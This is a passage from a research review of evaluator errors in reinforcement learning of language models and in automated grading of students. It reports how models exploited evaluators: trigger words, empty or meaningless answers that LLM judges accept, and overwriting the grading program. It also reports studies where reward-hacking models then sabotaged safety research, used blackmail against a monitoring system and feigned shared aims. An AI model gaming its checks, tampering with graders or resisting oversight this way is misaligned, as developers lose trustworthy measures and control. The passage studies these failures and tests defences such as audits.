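Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to a collapse if common and had little effect if rare. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

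Egashira and colleagues explain that a rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage fades because correct answers do not reinforce it. That can't be the whole explanation, because an answer containing the trigger always passes during training. Timing probably matters too. If the model learns to solve the problems before it uses the trigger often, nearly all its attempts pass anyway and the trigger no longer gives an advantage.

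A trigger that works only sometimes is also less dangerous. When "python" caused only 80% of wrong answers to pass, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model did not exploit the word, presumably because correct answers passed more reliably.

### Fewer false passes, worse training

In another test, Egashira and colleagues took an evaluator that accepted numbers slightly above or below the right answer and made versions that accepted errors in only one direction. These versions have fewer false passes at the start because they accept half the range of wrong answers, but they led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

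Suppose the right answer is 100 and the margin is 10%. The two-sided evaluator accepts anything from 90 to 110, so a model that aims for the middle of the accepted range still aims for 100. An evaluator that accepts only 100 to 110 rewards a model for aiming at 105, because its errors all push the model upward. Anyone who compared the two evaluators before training by false-pass rate, accuracy or J would therefore have chosen the worse one.

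### False fails that did harm

A model can avoid a systematic false fail only if it can find another way to give the correct answer. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues failed every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a long delay. If an evaluator rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, the model has no accepted way to answer and learns nothing from those problems.

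Even in the runs that Egashira and colleagues class as delayed, OLMo did not always match the 93.5% it scored with a perfect evaluator. It scored 80.0% with random false fails and 84.6% when the evaluator required the formula marker. Longer training might have closed these gaps, but the runs do not show that it would.

False fails can also make false passes worse. When the evaluator failed answers in English but passed other answers containing "Certainly", Qwen was again only delayed, because it rarely used the English word in Chinese answers. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had caused that.

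### Judges that models learned to fool

Exploitable false passes also occur in evaluators that researchers build for real use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and science problems. A rule-based checker marked each answer first, and an LLM judge then reviewed the answers the checker had failed, to recover any that were correct.

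The team fine-tuned a small general-purpose judge on about 20,000 examples of marking answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rule-based checker had failed, fine-tuning raised the precision of the judge's passes from 68% to 73% and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. The fine-tuned judge made fewer false passes and fewer false fails, but training with it produced worse results.

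| Source of the reward | Mathematics, DeepscaleR problems | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 problems | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Checker and general-purpose judge | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Checker and fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Checker and general-verifier, another trained judge | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

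These are the best scores during each run, so they understate the damage. On the DeepscaleR problems, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped after about 450 steps, while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked as correct fell steeply. The model had begun to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, and the judge accepted them. The judge's training examples came from another model's attempts to solve problems, so they probably included few answers like these.

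The general-verifier judge was more accurate still, yet it produced good results without any sign of exploitation. But when Huang and colleagues tested six types of meaningless or manipulative answer, general-verifier accepted 4% to 29% of them, depending on the type, and the original general-purpose judge accepted 5% to 26%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to exploit the general-purpose judge. A stronger model might find the same weaknesses, so a successful run with one model does not prove that a judge is safe to use with another.

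Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with another judge in which 10 runs on MATH problems differed only in their random seeds, and 5 collapsed, mostly because the model began to submit empty answers. In a third case, about 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a solution.

Rule-based checkers can also have errors that models can exploit. In one set of logic tasks, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer gave each example the right label. The models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

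Some models can change the evaluator itself. When Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was able to overwrite the program that marked its code, its early tries at doing so failed, and it went back to ordinary solutions for a while. Later tries succeeded, and by the end it exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### When reward rises but correctness falls

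Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising pass rate hides a decline in correctness. Let A be the share of attempts that pass and h the share of passes that are false, so h equals one minus the precision of a pass. If the evaluator has no false fails, as they assume, then

share correct = A(1 − h).

Suppose 60% of attempts pass and 10% of those passes are false, so 54% of attempts are correct. Later 70% pass, but 30% of the passes are false. Now only 49% are correct, although the reward has risen by ten points. For small changes, correctness falls whenever

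A × (increase in h) > (1 − h) × (increase in A).

The left side is the correct work lost because false passes make up a larger share of the passes, and the right side is the correct work gained because more attempts pass.

Whether h itself grows depends on how the model's answers are related. Let G, H and N be the changes to the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, false passes and fails. The odds that a pass is false grow if

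(H − G) · (G − N) + h × |H − G|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours false passes over correct answers. This could happen if the model learns to imitate the look of a good solution, which is easier than solving the problem. The other term is never negative and grows with h, so false passes help produce more false passes. If leakage is negative enough, false passes become rarer.

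In the simplest case, with one possible answer of each kind, training raises the ratio of correct answers to false passes if correct answers start out more common, and lowers it if they start out rarer. In the team's simulations, reward and correctness both rose when 10% of passes were false at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also produced the effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the evaluator checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so an answer that copied the hint passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of answers to new problems passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made the trick very easy to find, because the model was trained before GRPO on example answers that used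 it.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably detect false passes from the training record alone, even if it includes every problem, answer, verdict and parameter update. Suppose the same model is trained with the same evaluator in two cases, and every answer that passes is correct in the first but some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, so with the same random choices the model produces the same answers and receives the same updates in both cases. The two records are therefore identical, and any method that flags false passes in one case also flags them in the other.

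For the same reason, no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer false passes without also risking fewer correct answers. In a third case, where the correct answers and the false passes trade places, an update that reduces false passes in the original case would reduce correct answers instead. Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point doesn't distinguish tricks from solutions, though it can slow the growth of a trick.

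This proof covers only what can be inferred from the verdicts. It does not apply to a person who sees an empty answer marked as a pass, because that person knows what the task requires and can tell at once that something is wrong. It also does not rule out monitors that read answers with some understanding of the task, though such monitors make errors of their own.

### What audits add

An audit can supply the missing information by having a person or a stronger check determine whether some of the passed answers are correct. In the STRICT example at the start of this section, auditing 100 passes would reveal about 9 wrong answers at the beginning, 19 at time 5, 37 at time 10 and 78 at time 20, while the reward rises.

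Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training:

1. Audit some of the answers that passed.
2. Estimate which change to the model would make the false passes less likely.
3. Remove the part of that change that would affect the total pass rate.
4. Add what remains to the ordinary update.

Because of step 3, the correction doesn't change the growth of the pass rate, so any reduction in false passes must be matched by an equal increase in correct passes. If the program audits a random quarter of the passes, it can count each false pass it finds four times to account for those in the passes it didn't check.

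In the digit task, this correction raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2% when the program audited every pass, and to 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the audits represent the false passes well and the correction outweighs the pressure from the ordinary reward. It also assumes that the audits make no mistakes and that there are no false fails. With an evaluator like STRICT, reducing false passes would not guarantee more correct answers.

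### Defences tested in training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models. The most direct defence is to occasionally replace the evaluator's verdict with a reference verdict. Egashira and colleagues did this every tenth step, which largely removed the plateaus. With the "python" trigger, the model still collapsed, but more slowly, and preventing the collapse required a reference verdict every second step.

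Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty evaluator passed every attempt and the model learned nothing from those GRPO steps. All the useful learning came from the reference verdicts. This works well if the developer can obtain enough of them, but the model could still fool the faulty evaluator if somebody later used that evaluator to report a score.

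Another defence is to retrain the judge on inputs that have fooled it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false passes during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that the original judge had allowed. However, a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and a stronger model could find such inputs too.

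A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning may be safer. Huang and colleagues tried one, and it accepted at most about 1% of each of the six types of meaningless or manipulative answer. During training, its pass rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's, and the model's scores kept improving. They suggest that written reasoning gives a manipulative answer more opportunity to mislead a judge. That is plausible, but they tested only one judge of this type in training.

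Closing a known loophole can work very well. In the logic tasks, a checker that did not accept lists of labels kept the reward close to the true score. For coding tasks, Gupta and Joshi report that an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable test suites for $3.60. In a separate set of tasks for AI agents, better protection of the evaluator reduced exploits from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. But researchers have mostly tested such repairs on finished models, and training might uncover loopholes that those models did not use.

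One team found a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the reward for attempts that showed it strongly. The share of attempts that exploited the evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Exploits were still about twice as common as solutions.

### When the habit spreads to other tasks

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the original task. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking in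 the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes models that were trained on examples of minor hacks and later found new ones in other settings.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct under conditions that made hacking very likely. They used 103 programming problems whose tests required wrong outputs, so honest solutions failed. The instructions also included hints for passing anyway, such as ending the program before any test ran. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to hack were hacking in nearly every attempt.

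These models then behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from adopting a monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that never learned to hack did not get worse, and neither did models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes. An LLM judge scored this behaviour, so the measured size of the effect depends partly on the judge's errors.

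The effect also depended on how the instructions described hacking. A model told during training that hacking was acceptable in this case still learned to hack, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as a model that had not learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

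Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this view of hacking in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as useful and acceptable. Afterwards, the model described hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But after it had learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

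These experiments do not show that ordinary false passes make a model malicious. The model had explicit hints about cheating, and honest work received no reward. A model that adds "Certainly" to a mostly correct solution, or trains on tests that miss a few bugs, is in a very different situation. The studies did not test whether such mild errors affect its wider behaviour.

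## How each error affects human students

Students usually move on after a pass and recheck their work after a fail. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an experiment on tutoring by LLMs, starts from the finding that people learn from practice, errors and even simple corrections. A false pass removes the correction, so the student stops too early, much as a software agent does when its wrong work passes. A false fail can lead to a useful review, wasted effort or doubt about a correct idea.

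Suppose a question asks what a short program does, and the program counts the positive numbers in a list. A student who answers "it adds up the positive numbers" and gets a pass may make the same mistake next time. A student who answers "it tells you how many numbers are above zero" and gets a fail may reread the program and become more confident in that answer, or may decide that the program must do something else.

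### An experiment with rigged verdicts

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, measured these effects in an introductory programming course of about 600 students at the University of Illinois. The course used questions like the one above. The grader was a simple statistical model based on the words and pairs of words in an answer. It was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. After every verdict, students saw examples of correct answers and sometimes a diagram explaining the code.

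The analysis covers 29 students who were interviewed and 36 who completed an online survey. The interviewees answered eight practice questions, and the survey participants answered six. Each student then answered a slightly altered version of every question, for example with "<" changed to ">", without feedback.

The researchers rigged four of the practice questions to produce enough errors. Every answer to two of them passed and every answer to the other two failed, and the students learned this only at the end. Interviewees also had to explain whether they thought each answer was correct. Survey participants worked alone and could click a button to report a mistaken verdict.

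A rigged pass is a false pass only if the student's answer is wrong, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign students to answer wrongly. Students who answer wrongly may also do worse later for other reasons, so Li and colleagues drew a causal diagram, a map of which factors could influence others, to decide what to control for. Their estimates of the total effect on learning adjust for the student, the question, the question order, and the student's confidence and expected grade.

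They compared false passes with justified fails, because the practice answer was wrong in both cases, and false fails with justified passes, because it was right in both. The table shows the estimated probability that a student answered the altered question correctly.

| Error | Setting | After a correct verdict | After the error | Odds ratio (94% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | Interview | 40.3% | 28.8% | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.74) |
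| False pass | Survey | 37.2% | 16.3% | 0.36 (0.23 to 0.48) |
| False fail | Interview | 67.1% | 61.7% | 1.01 (0.67 to 1.37) |
| False fail | Survey | 67.0% | 36.3% | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.41) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a correct later answer after the error by the odds after a correct verdict, so a value below 1 means that the error did harm. (The two probabilities in the third row imply a ratio of about 0.79 rather than 1.01, but both values are well inside the interval.)

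False passes harmed students in both settings, while false fails clearly harmed them only in the survey. There, false fails lowered the later score by 31 points, compared with 21 for false passes, but the 31-point estimate is based on only 19 false fails.

### Why students missed false passes

In the interviews, students recognised that a wrong answer was wrong 73% of the time after a justified fail, but only 37% of the time after a false pass. In the survey, the figures were 75% and 20%. After a false pass, students spent about a fifth less time on the feedback in the interviews and a third less in the survey. Even with equal time, they were less likely to admit a mistake if the grader had passed the answer. Some interviewees read the model answers and called their own wrong answer "similar".

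Most students did not notice the mistake after a false pass, and 60% of the wrong answers that followed a false pass repeated the original mistake or contained more errors. When students noticed the mistake, the false pass had no clear effect on their later answer.

False passes harmed stronger students as well as weaker ones. Among survey participants who expected an A, a false pass lowered the probability of a correct later answer from 45% to 19%. Among those who expected a B or C, it lowered the probability from 24% to 11%, a smaller drop in percentage points but a similar one in proportion. The stronger students also noticed fewer of the false passes (18% compared with 28%), possibly because they were more confident in their answers.

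### Which students false fails harmed

False fails harmed the survey participants, but the study detected no harm to the interviewees. Li and colleagues suggest that explaining their reasoning to an interviewer protected the interviewees. This is plausible because interviewees spent a median of 31 seconds on the feedback after a false fail, compared with 14 seconds for survey participants. However, time on feedback did not statistically explain later scores, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two settings.

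The interviews also suggest that false fails affected how students worded their answers more than what they understood. Of the 23 wrong answers that followed a false fail in either setting, 22 still showed a correct understanding of the code. One student decided after a false fail that the words "from list x" were unnecessary, then got a later question wrong by not naming the input. The course taught precise wording, so this was a loss, but probably a smaller one than misunderstanding the program.

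### STRICT or LENIENT for homework

Compared with LENIENT, STRICT makes 16 fewer false passes per 100 wrong answers and 16 more false fails per 100 correct ones. In the survey, a false pass cost 20.9 points on the later question and a false fail cost 30.7. With those costs, STRICT does less damage if the share of correct answers is below

20.9 / (20.9 + 30.7) = 41%.

The interview estimates give a threshold of 68%. About 35% of the practice answers in the survey and 38% of those in the interviews were correct, so STRICT does less damage in both settings, but only slightly less in the survey. LENIENT could do less damage in an exercise that most students get right.

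This calculation counts a badly worded answer and a misunderstood program as equal losses. Li and colleagues give more weight to understanding and recommend reducing false passes when the aim is to master the material. They also argue that false fails are easier to address, because teachers already encourage students to think about their mistakes, but few students study the feedback on an answer that passed.

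### What students revised in their essays

In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (2024), Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues found a similar pattern among younger students writing longer answers. American eighth-graders, usually 13 or 14 years old, used a simulated roller coaster to study energy and then wrote an essay about it. A program called PyrEval checked each essay for six important ideas and showed which ones it had found. The students then revised their essays.

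The researchers checked 360 PyrEval verdicts on essays by 60 students. They found 67 false passes, where PyrEval reported an idea that wasn't there, and 24 false fails, where it missed one that was. The published counts imply a false-pass rate of 45% and a false-fail rate of 11%, so PyrEval was much more lenient than LENIENT.

| Verdict on an idea | Students addressed the idea in their revision |
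|---|---|
| False fail | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Justified fail | about 58 of 81 (72%) |
| False pass | 15 of 67 (22%) |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the idea was missing in both. Students worked on the idea 72% of the time when PyrEval marked it missing and 22% of the time when PyrEval marked it present. The 92% figure is less encouraging than it looks because those students were revising an idea they had already included.

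The students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and PyrEval displayed its estimated confidence beside each verdict, but they still did not check most of the false passes. Students who left more false passes unaddressed scored slightly lower on a later physics test, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 34 students had complete data, and they had learned about the topic from other activities too.

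### Why complaints reveal mostly one kind of error

Students' sense of fairness depends largely on the errors they notice. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 70 students to estimate how often an earlier version of the grader, used in the same programming course, was wrong.

| | Actual | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 15% | 17% |
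| False-fail rate | 10% | 48% |
| Passed answers that were correct | 76% | 85% |
| Failed answers that were wrong | 94% | 55% |

The actual figures imply that about 35% of the answers were correct, so there were nearly three false passes for every false fail. Yet 90% of the students thought false fails were more common. The average estimate of the false-pass rate was close to the actual rate, but about 30% of the survey participants put it at zero, and 19 of the 22 interviewees had never considered that a wrong answer might pass.

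For every 10 points added to a student's estimate of the false-fail rate, the odds of considering the grading fair were about 30% lower, and the odds of being satisfied with the exam questions were about 34% lower. The estimates had no clear link with satisfaction on homework, where students could try again without losing marks. These are correlations from an exploratory study, and dislike of the grader may have raised some students' estimates.

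When interviewers raised the subject of false passes, 13 of the 22 students thought it unfair that others might get marks they had not earned. But students seldom notice when they get a false pass themselves and would gain nothing by reporting it, whereas a false fail is visible and lowers their mark.

Many complaints about false fails are also mistaken, because students often can't tell a false fail from a justified fail. A teacher who adjusted a grader in response to complaints would therefore keep making it more lenient, even if false passes were already the larger problem. The instructor of this course had deliberately set the grader to make more false passes, believing that false fails did more harm. The later experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this was probably the wrong choice for homework.

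False fails also led some students to tailor their answers to the grader. Most believed that it checked for keywords, and four interviewees memorised model answers or keywords. One wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, although the grader subtracted points for some words and longer answers usually scored lower.

### Retries, appeals and regrading

Azad, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, tested retries and appeals on a midterm exam in the same course. Each student had three attempts at one of these questions, and any attempt could earn full marks.

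Every student whose correct first answer was marked wrong got the marks on a later attempt, though a few got them with a wrong answer that passed. But among students who never gave a correct answer, the share who got the marks rose from 14.9% with one attempt to 32.9% with three. Many of them had made a new guess rather than rewording their answer. Azad and colleagues suggest allowing only two attempts and deducting 10% to 30% of the marks for the second.

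Retries are safer with a strict grader. If grading errors were independent and a student's answers were either all correct or all wrong, allowing three attempts would cut STRICT's false-fail rate from 18% to 0.6% and raise its false-pass rate from 2% to 5.9%. LENIENT's false-pass rate would rise from 18% to 45%.

After three attempts, 203 students still had no marks for the question. Of these, 69 appealed to a human grader, but only four of the 69 had a correct answer. Three students who did not appeal also had a correct answer, so appeals alone would have missed three of the seven remaining false fails. Appeals might work better when students have only one attempt, because more of the fails would then be false.

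In the course that Hsu and colleagues studied, staff regraded every exam answer the grader had failed, whether or not the student appealed. They also checked the passes to find the false-pass rate, but let students keep any marks given in error. The table compares what these measures can do about each error.

| Measure | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Showing model answers after the verdict | Students can discover them | Students can discover them, but often don't look |
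| Allowing retries | Corrects most of them | Adds more |
| Allowing appeals | Catches some of them | Catches almost none |
| Having staff regrade the fails | Catches nearly all of them | Catches none |
| Having staff check the passes | Catches none | Catches those they check |

Li and colleagues also propose, but did not test, having the grader explain why an answer passed. For example, it might tell a student that the answer identifies the input because it contains the words "list x". If those words weren't in the answer, or meant something else there, the student would have a specific reason to doubt the pass.

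### Evidence from LLM graders

LLM graders can make mistakes in their comments as well as in their verdicts. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an LLM commented on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students. The researchers gave it the correct answers, but 167 of its 2,389 comments (7.0%) contained errors, an average of more than two per student. The researchers warn that students may not notice some of these errors and could learn something false from them. A comment can also give a wrong reason for a correct verdict, which is neither a false pass nor a false fail.

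It is less clear how such errors affect learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of LLM feedback in statistics, still cites the experiment by Li and colleagues as evidence that false passes harm students. The grader in that experiment gave no written comments, and a fluent explanation could make a false pass more convincing or easier to question.

Complaints about LLM graders seem just as one-sided. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, had GPT-4 mark 155 students' answers to code-reading questions. When asked about negative experiences, 27 of 97 students said the grader was too strict. Only one student called it too lenient, in response to a question about positive experiences.

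About half of the students, chosen at random, also received information about how the grader worked and how accurate it had been in earlier tests. These students rated its accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the others. But they were no more willing to let it grade their exams, and the information did not noticeably reduce complaints about strictness.

Some courses let an LLM's grade stand unless the student objects. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) describes a bioinformatics course that did this with 119 students, who could ask for a human review of any answer. Five of the six LLMs agreed with the teaching assistants on about 85% to 90% of the marking criteria. Students can request a review to correct a false fail, but they have little reason to request one after a false pass.

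In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025) used an LLM both to grade work and to answer appeals. It changed the grade in 74% of 185 cases, whereas human graders had found only 6% of the appeals in Azad and colleagues' exam justified. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the courses and marking schemes differed and the later scheme allowed partial credit. The Gemini models gave in when Bui's simulated users criticised correct work, and the appeals LLM, which saw each student's objection, may sometimes have done the same, which can turn a justified fail into a false pass.

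## Comparing two evaluators when accuracy is not enough

Accuracy treats a false pass and a false fail as equally bad. Anyone who can estimate what each error costs can compare evaluators by their expected cost per item instead:

expected cost = (1 − r) × p × cost of a false pass + r × f × cost of a false fail.

The formula multiplies the false-pass rate p by the share of wrong work and the false-fail rate f by the share of correct work, because each error can occur only on that kind of work.

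Suppose an agent writes code changes for a company and an evaluator checks them. If a wrong change passes, engineers spend two hours finding and repairing the fault. If a correct change fails, somebody spends ten minutes re-examining it. For 1,000 changes, mistaken verdicts would cost this much working time:

| Share of changes that are correct | STRICT | LENIENT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38 hours | 289 hours |
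| 80% | 32 hours | 75 hours |
| 95% | 31 hours | 21 hours |

The general condition for this pair is simple because their error rates mirror each other. STRICT is better when

cost of a false pass / cost of a false fail > r / (1 − r).

The right side is 1/4 if 20% of the work is correct and 4 if 80% is correct. At 20%, STRICT is better even if a false pass does only a third as much harm as a false fail. In the code example, a false pass does 12 times as much harm as a false fail, so LENIENT is better only when more than about 92% of the changes are correct. For a different pair of evaluators, the right side is also multiplied by the stricter evaluator's extra false-fail rate and divided by its reduction in the false-pass rate.

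The thresholds for retries and homework are examples of this condition. When an agent can revise its work once, the expected loss from a false pass is the probability that a revision would have fixed the work, and from a false fail it is the probability that a revision will spoil it.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes a related measure, expected regret, the extra loss from relying on a classifier instead of the best possible decision rule. Its review of 2024 conference papers found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three conferences, ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. 1 − accuracy is itself an expected loss, in which a false pass and a false fail each count as 1.

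The formula assumes one verdict per item, with fixed error rates and a fixed amount of harm from each type of error. Under repeated sampling, each further attempt reduces the harm from a false fail. In training, a model can learn to produce false passes, so a value of p from before training can be far too low.

### The trade-off curve and the cutoff

STRICT and LENIENT could be a single evaluator with two cutoffs. Suppose an LLM judge gives every item a score, and the scores of correct and wrong work follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for correct work centered 2.97 standard deviations above the curve for wrong work. One cutoff then gives STRICT's error rates, and a lower one gives LENIENT's. Both are points on the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct work passed against the share of wrong work passed.

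The table shows the weighted error total at four cutoffs for 1,000 items, 20% of which are correct. The less serious error has a weight of 1 in each column.

| Cutoff | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Errors cost the same | False fail costs 4 times as much | False pass costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.1% | 54.8% | 110 | 439 | 118 |
| STRICT | 2% | 18% | 52 | 160 | 196 |
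| Middle | 6.9% | 6.9% | 69 | 110 | 564 |
| LENIENT | 18% | 2% | 148 | 160 | 1,444 |

To choose between neighbouring cutoffs, compare what changes. Moving from STRICT to the middle cutoff passes 22 more correct items and 39 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false fail costs at least 1.8 times as much as a false pass. The cheapest cutoff is the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

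[(1 − r) × cost of a false pass] / [r × cost of a false fail].

The slope is steep at high cutoffs, where lowering the cutoff admits mostly correct work, and flattens as the cutoff falls. A high cutoff is therefore better when false passes are very harmful or correct work is scarce. The middle cutoff has the highest J of the four, at 0.86, but its errors do a third more harm than STRICT's when a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful.

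The choice is easier if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are correct. The evaluator should then pass an item if its score is above

cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail).

If a false pass does four times as much harm as a false fail, an evaluator should pass only answers with a probability of being correct above 0.8. This requires calibrated scores. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator trained to produce them by reading many attempts at a mathematics problem together. The system stops generating once an answer's score exceeds a cutoff, which the developer sets to balance accuracy against waiting time. The system reached the same peak accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the time. Calibration can fail on new work, though, because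 the probability that an item with a given score is correct depends on the base rate as well as on the evaluator.

Developers can also make a judge stricter by changing its instructions, even if the judge gives no score. Dücker and colleagues built a grading agent called Gandalf and gave it a page of banking conventions. The share of criteria it marked as unmet then rose by 2.2 percentage points. It caught a larger share of the criteria that really were unmet, up 2.4 points, but the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were right fell by 3.0 points. F1, the study's main measure, did not clearly change.

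### A judge that was less accurate than rejecting everything

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, a method for improving an LLM judge's rubric. It starts with a general rubric, collects agent runs that the judge got wrong, and asks a language model to revise the rubric using the true outcomes. The team tested the revised rubric on 62 new customer-service runs from τ-bench, only 10 of which had succeeded. The judge throughout was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

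| Judge | Successes passed | False fails | False passes | Failures rejected | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricForge | 2 | 8 | 6 | 46 | 77.4% | 0.08 |
| General rubric | 2 | 8 | 9 | 43 | 72.6% | 0.03 |
| General rubric with four examples | 3 | 7 | 17 | 35 | 61.3% | −0.03 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 83.9% | 0 |
| Pass everything | 10 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 16.1% | 0 |

RubricForge's accuracy is fairly high and somewhat better than the general rubric's, but rejecting every run without reading it would be more accurate than either. J is close to zero for both judges because they pass successful runs only slightly more often than failed ones.

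RubricForge reduced false passes from 9 to 6, while both judges made 8 false fails. In one of the three runs that account for the difference, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The general rubric passed this run, and RubricForge rejected it.

Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as "about half as often", but a drop from 9 to 6 is a reduction of a third. The drop could also be due to chance, because if the two judges were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. On WebShop, an online-shopping test, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 among 47 failures. The false-fail rate is even less certain, because 8 errors on 10 successful runs are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

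Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate matters most, since a false pass releases a broken agent while a false fail leads only to a retry. By that rate alone, however, no evaluator can beat one that rejects every run. Compared with rejecting everything, RubricForge passes two good runs and six bad ones, so it is worth using only if a false fail does more than three times as much harm as a false pass. For the general rubric, the threshold is 4.5 times. Both thresholds require false fails to be more harmful than false passes, but Quinn and colleagues believe the opposite.

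The assumption that a false fail leads to only one retry also needs checking. It's reasonable if a good second attempt will probably pass, but these judges rejected eight good runs out of ten. At that rate, an agent would need five successful runs on average to get one accepted.

### What the other measures hide

Researchers often replace accuracy with a measure that is harder to inflate by giving everything the same verdict. Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf with different models on the same 2,464 banking criteria, so their results are a good test of these measures. The table compares two of the models using the published counts, averaged over three runs.

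| | Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash | Gandalf with GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False passes (831 criteria were unmet) | 115 (13.8%) | 22 (2.7%) |
| False fails (1,633 criteria were met) | 111 (6.8%) | 266 (16.3%) |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| F1, "unmet" as positive | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| J | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision of a pass | 93.0% | 98.4% |

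With GPT-6.1-Sol, Gandalf behaves much like STRICT. It makes 92 fewer false passes and 155 more false fails than with Gemini 3 Flash. Both differences are statistically clear, but the difference in F1 is not. GPT-6.1-Sol is the better choice if a false pass does more than 155/92, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a false fail. None of the measures in the lower part of the table gives this threshold.

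F1 combines the precision of the positive verdict with recall, the share of positive cases that the evaluator finds. With *a* for correct positive verdicts and *b* and *c* for the two kinds of error,

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

F1 counts both errors equally and ignores correct negative verdicts, so the result depends on which verdict is treated as the positive class. In the RubricForge test, passing everything gets the best F1 if a pass is positive (0.28, compared with 0.22 for RubricForge). Rejecting everything gets the best F1 if a fail is positive (0.91, compared with 0.87). F1 also changes with the base rate. Dücker and colleagues calculate that a grader that always answers "unmet" would score 0.504 on the banking tasks and 0.747 on a set of personal-productivity tasks where more criteria were unmet.

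Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

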